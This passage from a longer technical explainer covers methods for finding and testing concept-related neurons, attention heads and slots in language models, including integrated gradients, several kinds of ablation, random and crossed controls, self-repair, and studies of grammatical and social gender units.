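Su and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 208 attention heads, and selected five heads for each concept. When they reversed the sign of the five "French" heads, the share of French questions the model answered in French fell from 85% to under 2%. The "San Francisco" heads were less specific. Reversing their sign led the model to include New York, London and Chicago in a list of five cities in California. Su and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder feature they started from was itself polysemantic.

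The cosine ignores length, so a head that adds almost nothing can rank highly. The score also averages only over concept texts, so a head that pushes towards French on every text scores as well as one that does so only when the text is French. A high score therefore shows that a head is aligned with the concept's direction, but showing that it is selective requires a separate test.

### Working backwards from a predicted word

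*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, starts from the model's output. Let F(a) be the probability of a target word, such as "her", as a function of the activations a of all the neurons in a layer. Let a′ be a baseline, often with every activation at zero. The method gives neuron k this much credit for the prediction:

IG(k) = (a(k) − a′(k)) × ∫₀¹ F′ₖ(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt

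F′ₖ is the rate at which F changes with neuron k's activation. To compute the neuron's credit, the researcher moves all the activations together from the baseline to their actual values, averages F′ₖ along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in neuron k's activation. The credits of all the neurons add up to F(a) − F(a′). In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps.

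The averaging matters when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose the output is A + B, capped at 1, and both neurons have an activation of 1. Slightly changing or removing either neuron doesn't affect the output. But as both activations rise together from zero, each neuron affects the output until they reach ½, so each gets a credit of ½. Integrated gradients can therefore find components that the model could do without, which is useful in a search, but the credit doesn't measure whether a component is necessary.

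Credit also depends on the choice of baseline, and a baseline of all zeros may be a state that the network never enters. Each calculation covers one word in one sentence, so the researcher has to average over many sentences to draw conclusions about a concept. Even then, a head that carries forward the latest noun could get credit for "her" without being selective for "female". The repeated gradient calculations also take a lot of compute. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used attribution patching, which takes less compute and uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention without performing it. In Llama 3.1 70B, 19 of the top 20 heads were the same whether they were ranked by these estimates or by actual interventions.

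*Vocabulary projection* doesn't require running the model on any text. Multiplying a neuron's fixed output vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into word scores gives a list of the words the neuron promotes or suppresses. A neuron with "her", "she" and "herself" at the top of its list looks like a female neuron, but the words it promotes may differ from the words that activate it. The projection also ignores the layers between the neuron and the output, so it can mislead for neurons early in the network. Slots and attention heads have no fixed output vector, because their output depends on the text.

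*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to one next token may avoid the illusion found in BERT, because they should promote that token in any context. In its experiments, the top examples for each neuron came from at least two different text collections. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

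### Ranking neurons by their effect on a word list

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, combine a set of example texts with a list of concept words. To find neurons for hate speech in GPT-2 Large, an older model from OpenAI, they averaged its final-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments. They fed this concept vector back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token. Then they switched off one neuron at a time and added up the changes in the log-probabilities of the listed words:

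E(k) = Σ |log p(word without neuron k) − log p(word)|

The highest-scoring neurons are the "concept neurons". Because one vector represents all 2,000 examples, the method needs one run per neuron instead of one per neuron per example. But the model never receives such a vector as an input in normal use, and the calculation goes straight from the neuron's layer to the word scores, so it misses any effect that depends on later layers. Because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron that suppresses hateful words can also rank as highly as one that promotes them.

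Kavuri and colleagues tested the method by removing the top ten neurons and measuring the probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences. The probability averaged 0.000005, compared with 0.85 when they chose the ten neurons by vocabulary projection instead. They take the difference as evidence that their method finds neurons strongly associated with hate speech.

The probability may have collapsed because the model needs the ten neurons from *NEAT* for any text, not just hateful text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give each a probability of 0.00002, which is higher than the damaged model's probability. Removing the ten most active neurons, chosen without the word list, also cut the probability, to 0.007. Results on neutral sentences would help settle this, but the reported test covers only hateful ones.

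Their gender experiment is more convincing because its score includes a contrast. To find female neurons, they added up the changes for words such as "she" and "queen" and subtracted the changes for words such as "he" and "king". They then had the model predict the gender of people in short biographies. Removing the top female neuron cut accuracy for women from 95% to 14%, while accuracy for men stayed at 98%. The model then favoured masculine words for nearly everyone. The neuron may therefore make feminine words more likely relative to masculine ones, rather than represent what a text says about women.

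A third experiment is harder to interpret. GPT-2 preferred the more stereotypical sentence in 61% of 561 sentence pairs about Indian society. Removing 11 male neurons or 11 female neurons brought the figure to 50%. Kavuri and colleagues treat this as the removal of a bias, but a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score 50%.

### Representing a concept and computing with it

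Some of these methods look for components whose activity reflects a concept, and others look for components that affect the answer. The two approaches can find different components. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, applied both to the attention heads of four models. The concepts were relations, such as "opposite" or "plural", that the models had to infer from a few examples. The same relation appeared in English, in French or Spanish, and as a multiple-choice question.

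To find *concept heads*, researchers measured how similar a head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more alike when two prompts shared a relation, regardless of the prompts' format. To find *function heads*, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

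The top five concept heads and the top five function heads did not overlap in any of the models. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads, six heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. Two unrelated rankings would share about two, so the scores are not completely independent, but one poorly predicts the other.

A further test by Opiełka and colleagues suggests why. They took a prompt that would normally lead the model to translate "salty" into French, and added the heads' combined output for "opposite". When that output came from multiple-choice prompts, the concept heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. The function heads raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because multiple-choice answers begin with one. A head that largely determines the answer has to produce it in the required format, so its output changes with the format even when the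 concept doesn't. The residual stream keeps information available to every later layer, so a head can pick up a concept and represent it consistently while contributing little to the answer.

Pinier and colleagues extended the comparison to 17 models and a task with abstract patterns. Given a sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", the model had to supply the next word, "risk". They re-examined concept heads and function heads, and added *repetition heads*, which attend mainly to the repeated items. In Llama 3.1 70B, heads with high repetition scores also tended to have high concept scores, and the two groups occupied overlapping layers. These findings are consistent with repetition heads supplying the concept heads with the pattern, but do not establish that they do.

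Removing 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of later concept heads. The repetition heads contributed to the answer, but the representation of the pattern did not depend on them.

Across the 17 models, removing function heads lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. The largest difference was 21 points for concept heads and 11 for repetition heads. Concept heads therefore contribute to the answer, but less than function heads, which were chosen for their effect on it. A fourth group, which attended to the odd item out, was easy to recognise in all the models, yet removing it usually reduced accuracy less than removing random heads. Pinier and colleagues caution that an effect may be small because other heads do the same job.

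These studies examined relations and sequences, so categories such as "female" might behave differently. But the same gap could exist in the Prototype Transformer, because GPT-5.1 judged slots only by what the write gate puts into them. A slot could score 10 for "female" even if later tokens rarely read from it.

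## How ablation tests whether a component is needed

To find out whether a model needs a component, researchers ablate it and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The result depends on what they replace the component's output with, how they measure the damage and what they compare the damage with.

### Five ways to remove a component

Let a(x) be a component's output on input x. The output is a number for a neuron and a vector for an attention head or a slot. The main ablation methods differ in what they replace a(x) with.

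| Operation | What replaces a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 |
| Averaging | ā = (1/N) × Σ a(xₙ), the mean over N positions in a reference text |
| Swapping | a(x′), the component's output on another input x′ |
| Re-initialising | a(x; θ′), the output that new random weights θ′ produce |
| Masking a gate | the output when a slot's write or read weights are 0 |

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 over ordinary text, and is 6 at "girls" and 4 at "boys". Setting the activation at "girls" to zero lowers it by 6, replacing it with the average lowers it by 1, and replacing it with the value from "boys" lowers it by 2. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the model's score for "her", the score falls by 3, 0.5 and 1. The neuron would therefore seem six times as important to a researcher who used zero as to one who used the average.

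Most of that difference has nothing to do with gender. The neuron adds about 5 units on any text, and zeroing it removes them along with the extra unit at "girls". For this reason, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) replaces a head's output with its average instead of zero. The head then still adds a constant vector to the residual stream but no longer responds to the input. Later layers adapted to that constant during training, so zeroing the head does extra damage and makes it look more important than it is.

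The average depends on the reference text. If a researcher averages the example neuron's activation only over sentences about women, the mean will be about 6, and the ablation will change almost nothing at "girls". The neuron will seem irrelevant because the replacement value still carries the concept. A test of "female" therefore needs reference text that also covers men and other subjects.

Swapping needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which call for "are" and "is". Swapping in values from the second phrase removes the evidence for "are" and supplies evidence for "is", so the model may do worse than it would with no information about grammatical number.

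Re-initialising gives the component fresh random weights, drawn in the same way as at the start of training. Its output still varies with the input, but the variation no longer reflects training. If a researcher redraws only a neuron's input weights, however, the neuron still produces its trained output vector, but after the wrong words. A neuron that used to promote "her" after "girl" might now promote it after "bridge". Since each draw produces a different component, the researcher has to repeat the test with several draws.

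Masking applies to layers with gates, such as the Prototype Transformer's. Suppose a token gets 88% of its information from slot A and 12% from slot B. Setting A's weight to zero after the softmax leaves only B's content, still weighted at 12%. Excluding A before the softmax also amplifies B, because the remaining weights must add up to 1 and the token then gets 100% of its information from B.

Halving every token's write-gate weight for a slot has no effect, because the slot holds a weighted average. Setting all of those weights to zero makes the average zero divided by zero, so the researcher has to decide what the slot should return. If it returns a vector of zeros, masking the write gate after the softmax has the same effect on the layer's output as masking the read gate after the softmax.

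### States that don't occur in normal use

Each of these operations can put the network in a state that no real text would produce. If the example neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 7, later layers never received a zero from it during training. Zeroing the neuron may therefore worsen the output because the value is unfamiliar to those layers, rather than because the neuron's information is missing. Han and colleagues call zeroing common but, for this reason, problematic.

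Averages can be just as unnatural. A neuron that is always either 0 or 10 might average 5, a value it never takes. An average of vectors also tends to be shorter than the vectors themselves. If a head writes (1, 0) for singular nouns and (0, 1) for plural ones, and the two are equally common, its average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71 instead of 1 and corresponds to neither kind of noun.

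Han and colleagues prefer swapping because it gives each component a value that the component has for some input. The combination of values may still be new to the network. If one neuron has its value from "boys" while all the others have theirs from "girls", later layers receive contradictory signals about the same word. A re-initialised component can produce patterns that never arose in the trained network. Masking a read gate after the softmax can leave a token with weights that add up to 12% instead of 100%.

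Repeating the experiment with another operation helps to distinguish the effect of losing information from this kind of disruption. Han and colleagues report similar results when they used averaging or zeroing instead of swapping. Because these operations disturb the network in different ways, the agreement makes disruption a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out a disturbance common to all of them.

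### Measuring the damage

Suppose a model gives "her" a probability of 40% after "The girl lost", and 30% once a researcher has ablated a component. The target probability has fallen by 10 percentage points, which is a relative change of −25%. The change in log probability is −0.29. If p is the probability before the ablation and p′ the probability after it, then

relative change = (p′ − p) / p

change in log probability = ln p′ − ln p = ln(p′ / p)

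The unit of the second measure is the *nat*, which simply means that the logarithm is natural. The measures can rank the same results very differently:

| Before | After | Change in points | Relative change | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | −10 | −25% | −0.29 |
| 95% | 85% | −10 | −11% | −0.11 |
| 12% | 2% | −10 | −83% | −1.79 |
| 0.04% | 0.03% | −0.01 | −25% | −0.29 |

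The first and last rows show the same relative change, but only the change in the first row would make much difference to the text a model writes. A relative change is therefore hard to interpret without the starting probability.

The result also depends on how researchers average across sentences. Suppose the ablation lowers the target probability from 40% to 30% in one sentence and raises it from 1% to 2% in another. The average of the two relative changes is +37.5%, which suggests that the ablation helped. But the average probability falls from 20.5% to 16%, a relative change of −22%. Both calculations are correct, so "the average relative change" is ambiguous unless the report says how it was calculated.

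Accuracy is easier to understand but can miss large effects. If ablation lowers the probability of "her" from 60% to 51% and raises that of "his" from 40% to 49%, the model still ranks the right word, "her", first. Its accuracy is unchanged, although the lead of "her" has shrunk from 20 points to 2. If "her" lost two more points to "his", the answer would count as wrong.

Some researchers scale the damage to the ability they are studying. Wang gave models 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Nothing predicts the first block, but a model can predict the second by looking back at the first, an ability known as *induction*. The induction gain G is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, where loss is the negative log probability of the correct token. The share of the ability that an ablation destroys is then

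share destroyed = 1 − G(ablated) / G(intact)

In GPT-2 small, the losses on the first and second blocks are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, so the gain is 12.40. Removing five particular heads changes the losses to 12.51 and 7.65. The gain falls to 4.86, so the ablation destroys about 61% of it. This share can exceed 100% if the second block becomes harder to predict than the first.

### Necessity and sufficiency

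A component is *strictly necessary* if the prediction fails without it, and *necessary to a degree* if the prediction only gets weaker. Testing for strict necessity requires a definition of failure, such as accuracy no better than guessing. The fall from 40% to 30% for "her" is evidence only that the component is necessary to a degree.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a transformer with 51 million parameters on children's stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model later had to repeat. The fully trained model answered correctly 84% of the time. Zeroing one head in the first layer cut this to 60%, and zeroing that head and three others cut it to 15%. The model needs the four heads for most of its performance, but not to beat chance, since guessing among the 512 possible codes would succeed only about 0.2% of the time.

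*Sufficiency* is a separate property. A component is sufficient if the model still makes the same prediction when the researcher keeps it and ablates the alternatives. Arora and colleagues tested this with their group of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Sufficiency depends on which other parts are left running. In that experiment, the neurons still relied on the model's attention heads for information about the subject.

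Necessity and sufficiency can come apart completely. Suppose two components, A and B, can both supply the information that the subject is female. In one network either component is enough, and in another the model needs both. The target probability for "her" might then be:

| Components left intact | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 40% | 10% |
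| B only | 40% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

In the first network, each component is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the second, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

### Redundancy and self-repair

The first network shows why a single ablation with no effect doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. A researcher who removed A, restored it and then removed B would see 40% both times. They would have to remove both at once to see that the prediction depends on them. The model doesn't need A, but A is still involved in predicting "her".

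Wang found a pattern of this kind in GPT-2 small. Wang used only the model's weights to group heads that seemed well placed to pass information to one another. One group of 30 heads contained the five that were best at attending to the right token in a repeated block. Wang then averaged out parts of the other 25. Ablating one of them, a head that attends to the previous token, removed 1.9% of the induction gain, and ablating the other 24 removed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together removed 72.9%, far more than the 15.4% expected from adding the two separate effects.

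Results from GPT-2 Medium show even more clearly the risk of judging heads by what they respond to. When Wang ablates only the five heads with the strongest induction pattern, they account for just 4.7% of the gain. The other 42 heads in their group account for 75.4%, and the whole group accounts for 93.4%, more than the two shares combined. Joint ablation also has the larger effect in Xu's model, where the drops from removing each of the four heads singly add up to about 37 percentage points, but removing all four together causes a drop of 69.

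Components can look redundant in results like these without duplicating one another. Suppose a model chooses between "her" and "his", and components A and B each add 3 to the score of "her". With both intact, "her" leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8%. Removing either one reduces the lead to 3 and the probability to 95.3%, a loss of only 4.5 points. Removing both reduces the probability to 50%. A and B contribute separately to the score, but the softmax flattens out when one answer is far ahead, so removing only one of them changes the probability little. Accuracy has a similar threshold, which could explain part of Xu's result. Reporting the change in score alongside the probability helps to distinguish separate contributions from duplicated ones.

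Later components can also compensate for an ablation during the same prediction by changing their output, which is called *self-repair*. This differs from ordinary redundancy, where a second component was already supplying the information. Researchers can detect self-repair by measuring a head's effect twice. First they remove the head's contribution from the final sum while holding everything else fixed, and then they ablate the head and let the later layers respond. If the score for the right word falls by 2 in the first test but by only 0.5 in the second, later components have made up 1.5 of the loss.

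*Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) described an early case of compensation in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed those heads, other "backup" heads did much of the copying instead. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reported that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly silences parts of a network during training, so compensation doesn't depend on training with missing parts.

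Later work suggests that self-repair is widespread but unreliable. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on general text instead of one narrow task. The later layers usually restored only part of the lost effect, the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected. Two mechanisms each explained part of the repair, and neither requires a spare copy of the head. First, the normalisation step before the output rescales the residual stream, so if an ablation makes the stream smaller, this step enlarges what remains. Second, some neurons normally counteract a head's output and stop doing so when that output disappears.

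Researchers can account for redundancy by removing components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested all 31 non-empty subsets of selected groups of five heads. A model with 384 slots has 73,536 pairs of slots, before counting larger groups. Researchers therefore need a way to choose groups, such as by shared responses to a concept or strong connections in the weights. A redundant component left out of the group can still hide the group's effect.

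The Shapley value summarises such tests by averaging a component's effect over every order in which the researcher could remove the group's components. In the table above, A's Shapley value is 15 points whether either component is enough or the model needs both. The average divides the credit fairly but doesn't show which kind of dependence produced it, so the results for the separate subsets are worth reporting as well.

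### Random controls

Removing any part of a network may do some damage. To test whether the damage comes from a component's special role, researchers also ablate similar components as a control and compare the effects. The controls should match the targets in number, type and layer, and preferably in how active they are on the test text, because silencing a highly active neuron disturbs the network more than silencing one whose activation is nearly always zero.

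In Xu's model, removing the four target heads from the first layer reduced accuracy to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer as a control left it at about 85%. Removing all 16 heads in the layer reduced accuracy to 13%, but it also made the perplexity of stories more than nine times as high. Perplexity rose by only about 12% without the target heads and 10% without the control heads. The target heads therefore matter much more for recalling the code than for predicting stories.

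One random set is not enough for comparison, because some random sets happen to contain important components. When Wang removed 24 target heads from GPT-2 small, the model lost 13.5% of its induction gain. Removing each of five matched random sets caused a median loss of 5.6%, but one of those sets caused a loss of 36.1%. The target heads therefore look more important than random heads when compared with the median, but less important when compared with that one set.

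A simple calculation shows how many draws a claim needs. If the researcher draws K random sets, and m of them do at least as much damage as the targets, a standard estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

p = (m + 1) / (K + 1)

With five draws, p can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17%. Reaching the conventional 5% threshold requires at least 19 draws, all less damaging than the targets. Fewer draws can still be persuasive if the targets do much more damage than any of them. Removing all 30 heads in Wang's GPT-2 group destroyed 94.7% of the gain, while the most damaging of five random sets destroyed 4.9%.

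Removing the 30 heads also raised the loss on general text by 0.51 nats per token, equivalent to a 67% increase in perplexity, so it is unclear how specific the heads are to induction. They are important for induction, but either they also have other functions or induction helps predict a great deal of ordinary text.

The same experiment on GPT-Neo-125M, an open model from EleutherAI, failed its control. Removing the target group of 32 heads destroyed 101.3% of the induction gain, but removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 97.1%. These random sets included two of the target heads, because at least one layer had too few others to choose from. Wang therefore also drew 32 heads from outside the group, without matching the layers, and removing these still destroyed 63.5%.

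Wang links this to the model's unusual residual stream, in which a single dimension accounts for 43% of the variance, and treats the result as a caveat. Removing almost any set of heads seems to disrupt this model enough to stop it copying. The test therefore can't distinguish the 32 heads from the rest, and they may still be important.

A control can fail because it includes heads from the group being tested. In Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model, the target group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. Ablating layer-matched controls removed 90.5% of the gain, but half of the heads in those controls came from the target group. Ablating controls with no target heads removed only 2.9%.

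Heads with another supposed function can also serve as a comparison. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step. They identified "reasoning heads" that this training had activated, and zeroed about five to ten of them. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 30.0 to 26.6, equivalent to one question out of 30. Zeroing heads chosen for their role in trivia questions reduced the scores on AIME 2024 and three other tests to zero.

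Probably either the model needs the trivia heads to produce coherent text of any kind, or zeroing them caused the sort of disruption described earlier. They are unlikely to do most of the model's mathematics. The reasoning heads also don't stand out from heads that were active before the model's reasoning training. Removing the reasoning heads did more harm on the two AIME papers, but removing the older heads did more harm on science questions and on another mathematics test. In a 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads *raised* the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the new heads may confuse the model. Without random controls, it is hard to know how much of any of these changes is due to the heads' function.

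### Crossed tests

A random control shows whether the targets matter more than other components, but not whether they matter more for one concept than for another. To test this, researchers remove each concept's components in turn and measure the effect on every concept. For example, they might ablate a "female" slot and then a "New Zealand" slot, measuring the probabilities of both "her" and "Zealand" after each ablation.

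Testing in both directions is important because some predictions may be more sensitive than others to any ablation. Suppose removing the "female" slot lowers "her" by 25% and "Zealand" by 2%. This difference could arise simply because "her" is more sensitive. But if removing the "New Zealand" slot lowers "Zealand" much more than "her", that sensitivity can't explain both results.

Han and colleagues ran a large crossed test on six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used gradients to estimate which neurons mattered most and selected the top 0.1%, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ran each of the other tasks with those neurons set to the values they had on the alternative version of the question.

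| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains, though the main text doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Han and colleagues never tested a task by removing its own neurons, because the selection method would almost guarantee an effect. The within-domain figures are more impressive for this reason, since the neurons selected for one task also had to matter for another.

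However, some tasks within a domain are very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test whether words like "this" and "these" agree with the noun that follows, and several arithmetic tasks appear once in digits and once in words. Neurons that transfer between such tasks may handle one grammatical rule or one kind of sum rather than the whole domain.

Shared vocabulary could also make tasks from the same domain use the same neurons. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. The neurons they found separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. That suggests the divisions between kinds of reasoning depend on the model being able to solve the problems. Because the evidence concerns broad domains and more than a thousand neurons at a time, it supports using crossed tests for single concepts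 but isn't a basis for predicting their results.

### Moving a component's output to another prompt

A component can pass a crossed test without carrying the information its label suggests. Quirke examined this possibility in attention heads of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using simple problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The experiments put heads through four checks:

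1. Zeroing the head damages one kind of problem more than the others.
2. A simple classifier can read the kind of problem from the head's output.
3. Putting the head's normal output back, in the same prompt, repairs most of the damage.
4. Moving the head's output to a different prompt makes the model perform the original prompt's computation.

For the first check, Quirke subtracted the largest damage to any other problem type from the damage to the target type. There were 18 combinations of model and problem type, counting factual questions as a sixth type. In 13 of them, the search found a group of up to five heads whose removal was clearly selective. The classifiers identified the problem type from the selected groups' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy.

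Tests on clock-time problems in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B illustrate the later checks. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when the output was restored only while the model produced the answer. The head therefore seemed to act before the answer began, as a head that selects addition or subtraction would.

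Quirke then took this head's output from a prompt that asked the model to add times and inserted it into a matching prompt that asked for subtraction. This raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but inserting the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The scores of unrelated answers rose too. These results suggest that the head's output wasn't specifically an instruction to add.

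Among the heads and groups that Quirke presents as representative, eight passed the first three checks but failed the fourth. In five cases, the answer from the original prompt became less likely or hardly more likely. In the other three, its likelihood rose no more than in the controls. A head might be needed because it tracks the general context or the answer's format, and a classifier could still read the type of problem from its output.

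To test a "female" component, a researcher could take its output from "The girl lost" and insert it at the same position in "The boy lost". If the component carries the subject's gender, this should make "her" more likely, and by more than inserting its output from another sentence about a boy. A component that only signals that the subject is a person could pass an ablation test for "her" but would fail this one.

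Failure at the fourth check is harder to interpret than success. Quirke completed the full test in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Quirke also tried the method on a *function vector*, an average internal state that could make a model carry out a task in earlier research, to see whether the method could detect a movable instruction at all. Adding the vector to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task.

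A second check used a tiny transformer, trained from three random seeds to add and subtract. In one of the three resulting models, a compact internal state determined which operation the model performed. Quirke could override this state, raising the success rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two models didn't form a strong state, so the method couldn't be tested on them. Neither check involved moving an attention head's output against an explicit instruction, as the main experiment required. So Quirke doesn't claim that the models lack a movable instruction. It might be spread across several heads or stored in neurons that the experiment didn't change.

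## Gender units and neurons in other networks

Yordanov and colleagues found slots in the Prototype Transformer that respond to "female" and "male". Several years earlier, other researchers had found components that handle gender in networks of a very different design. The clearest case is a small group of units that store whether an Italian noun is masculine or feminine. Researchers later turned to English and to transformers, and studied whether a model's stereotypes about women and men can be removed without also removing the information that a sister is female.

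### A memory for grammatical gender

Italian adjectives agree with the nouns they describe. In "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective must be the masculine "basso" because it describes the boy, although the nearer noun, "donna", is feminine and would call for "bassa". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues used sentences like this in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) to test networks trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia to predict the next word. A network got a sentence right if it gave the correct form of the adjective a higher probability than the wrong one.

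The distracting noun makes this a test of memory. A network can succeed by copying the gender of the latest noun when both nouns have the same gender, but that strategy always fails when the genders differ. The network then has to retain the boy's gender while it processes the words about the woman.

These were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a fixed set of numbers from each word to the next. Like the Prototype Transformer, they can't look back at an individual earlier word. Each network had 1,300 units of a kind called long short-term memory (LSTM). Every unit has a stored value c, which it updates at each word:

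c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here g(t) is new content from the current word. The input gate i(t) and the forget gate f(t) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes for each word. An input gate near 1 lets new content in, while a forget gate near 1, despite its name, preserves the old value.

Suppose a unit stores +1 for a masculine subject and −1 for a feminine one. Its value is +1 after "ragazzo", and the network predicts the adjective four words later, after "accanto alla donna è". If the input gate stays shut and the forget gate stays at 0.98, the value is still about 0.92 by then. If the input gate opened fully at "donna", the −1 would almost cancel the stored value, leaving about −0.06. A slot's write gate works similarly to the input gate, but a slot's decay is the same for every word, whereas an LSTM unit's forget gate can change from one word to the next.

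Lakretz and colleagues observed this gate pattern in units that store grammatical number (singular or plural). The input gate opens at the subject and then closes until the verb, while the forget gate stays high throughout. For gender, they plotted the value stored by the most important unit in one network. This value differed between masculine and feminine subjects until the adjective, even when the distracting noun had the other gender. The unit's outgoing weights also separated masculine adjectives from feminine ones.

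To find such units, the researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and ranked them by how much damage this did. They then zeroed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten. They did this in 20 networks with the same design and training text but different random starting weights. Zeroing one unit sharply reduced performance on gender, and zeroing three, about 0.2% of the network, brought it close to chance (0.5). With three units zeroed, performance averaged 0.56 across the 20 networks for a masculine subject with a feminine distractor and 0.52 for the reverse.

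Both scores were near 0.5, which suggests that the damaged networks had largely lost the subject's gender and had no consistent substitute for it. Copying the gender of the latest noun would have pushed both scores towards zero, while treating every subject as masculine would have put the first score close to 1 and the second close to 0. By contrast, as the researchers removed more units that track grammatical number, performance on plural subjects fell below chance because the networks defaulted to the singular.

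According to Lakretz and colleagues, all 20 networks handled gender with very few units. They searched each network separately, so this is good evidence that a small group of units with the same function recurs, but not that the units occupy the same positions. Networks can also differ in how they encode a feature. Nineteen of the networks had a number unit with the typical pattern. In seven of these, a single unit represented singular and plural with opposite signs, while the others had units dedicated to one value. A researcher who looked only for high activations on feminine words could therefore miss a unit that represents "feminine" with a negative value.

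In an earlier English network, removing the two most important number units damaged agreement across a distracting noun but not over short distances. Other units also encoded number, but only that of the most recent noun. A mechanism this small also has difficulty storing two subjects at once. When one long-distance agreement was nested inside another, the Italian network did worse than chance on the inner verb. The researchers ran these nested tests on number rather than gender.

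The Italian units may represent only grammatical gender, so it would be a mistake to call them "male" or "female" units in the sense of people's gender. Every Italian noun has a grammatical gender, including "sedia" ("chair"), which is feminine, and "tavolo" ("table"), which is masculine. The two kinds of gender can conflict, since "guardia" ("guard") is feminine even when the guard is a man. In Lakretz and colleagues' examples, such as "ragazzo" and "donna", they coincide, and the article "il" marks the subject as masculine before the noun, so a unit could track the subject's gender without representing anything about men and women. Sentences about chairs and tables, or about male guards, would help to separate the two kinds of gender.

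### Facts and stereotypes in English

English adjectives don't change with gender, so a model's knowledge of gender shows up mainly in its choice of pronouns and other gendered words. Some of these choices follow from a word's definition, as when a model uses "she" for a sister. Others follow from social expectation, as when it uses "she" for a nurse. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls the first kind factual gender and the second stereotypical gender, and introduces a collection of 91,490 prompts to compare them.

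| Type of prompt | Example | Expected next word |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, from a noun | The sister is nice, isn't | she |
| Factual, from a name | Mary identifies as | female |
| Stereotypical, from an occupation | The nurse is nice, isn't | she |
| Stereotypical, from an adjective | The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer: | Female |
| Stereotypical, in the answer | She is a | nurse |

The second row is a simplification, because a name does not always reliably indicate a person's gender. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge this but follow earlier studies in counting names as factual.

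They studied two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 7B, using a sample of about 7,000 prompts. They first looked for *circuits*, sets of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour without the rest of the network. For each type of prompt, they estimated how important each connection was by comparing a prompt with a version about the other gender. They kept the smallest set of connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. Even a circuit of 100,000 connections is less than 7% of the total in these models.

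In Llama, one circuit predicts "female" or "male" from a noun like "sister" and another predicts it from a stereotype, and the two share 42% of their combined connections. The matching pair of circuits for predicting "she" or "he" shares 46%. The overlap is only 11% between two circuits that start from stereotypes but predict different kinds of word, a pronoun in one case and a gender word in the other. OLMo shows the same ordering, with a smaller difference. The circuits therefore seem to divide more by the kind of word the model has to produce than by whether the evidence is a fact or a stereotype.

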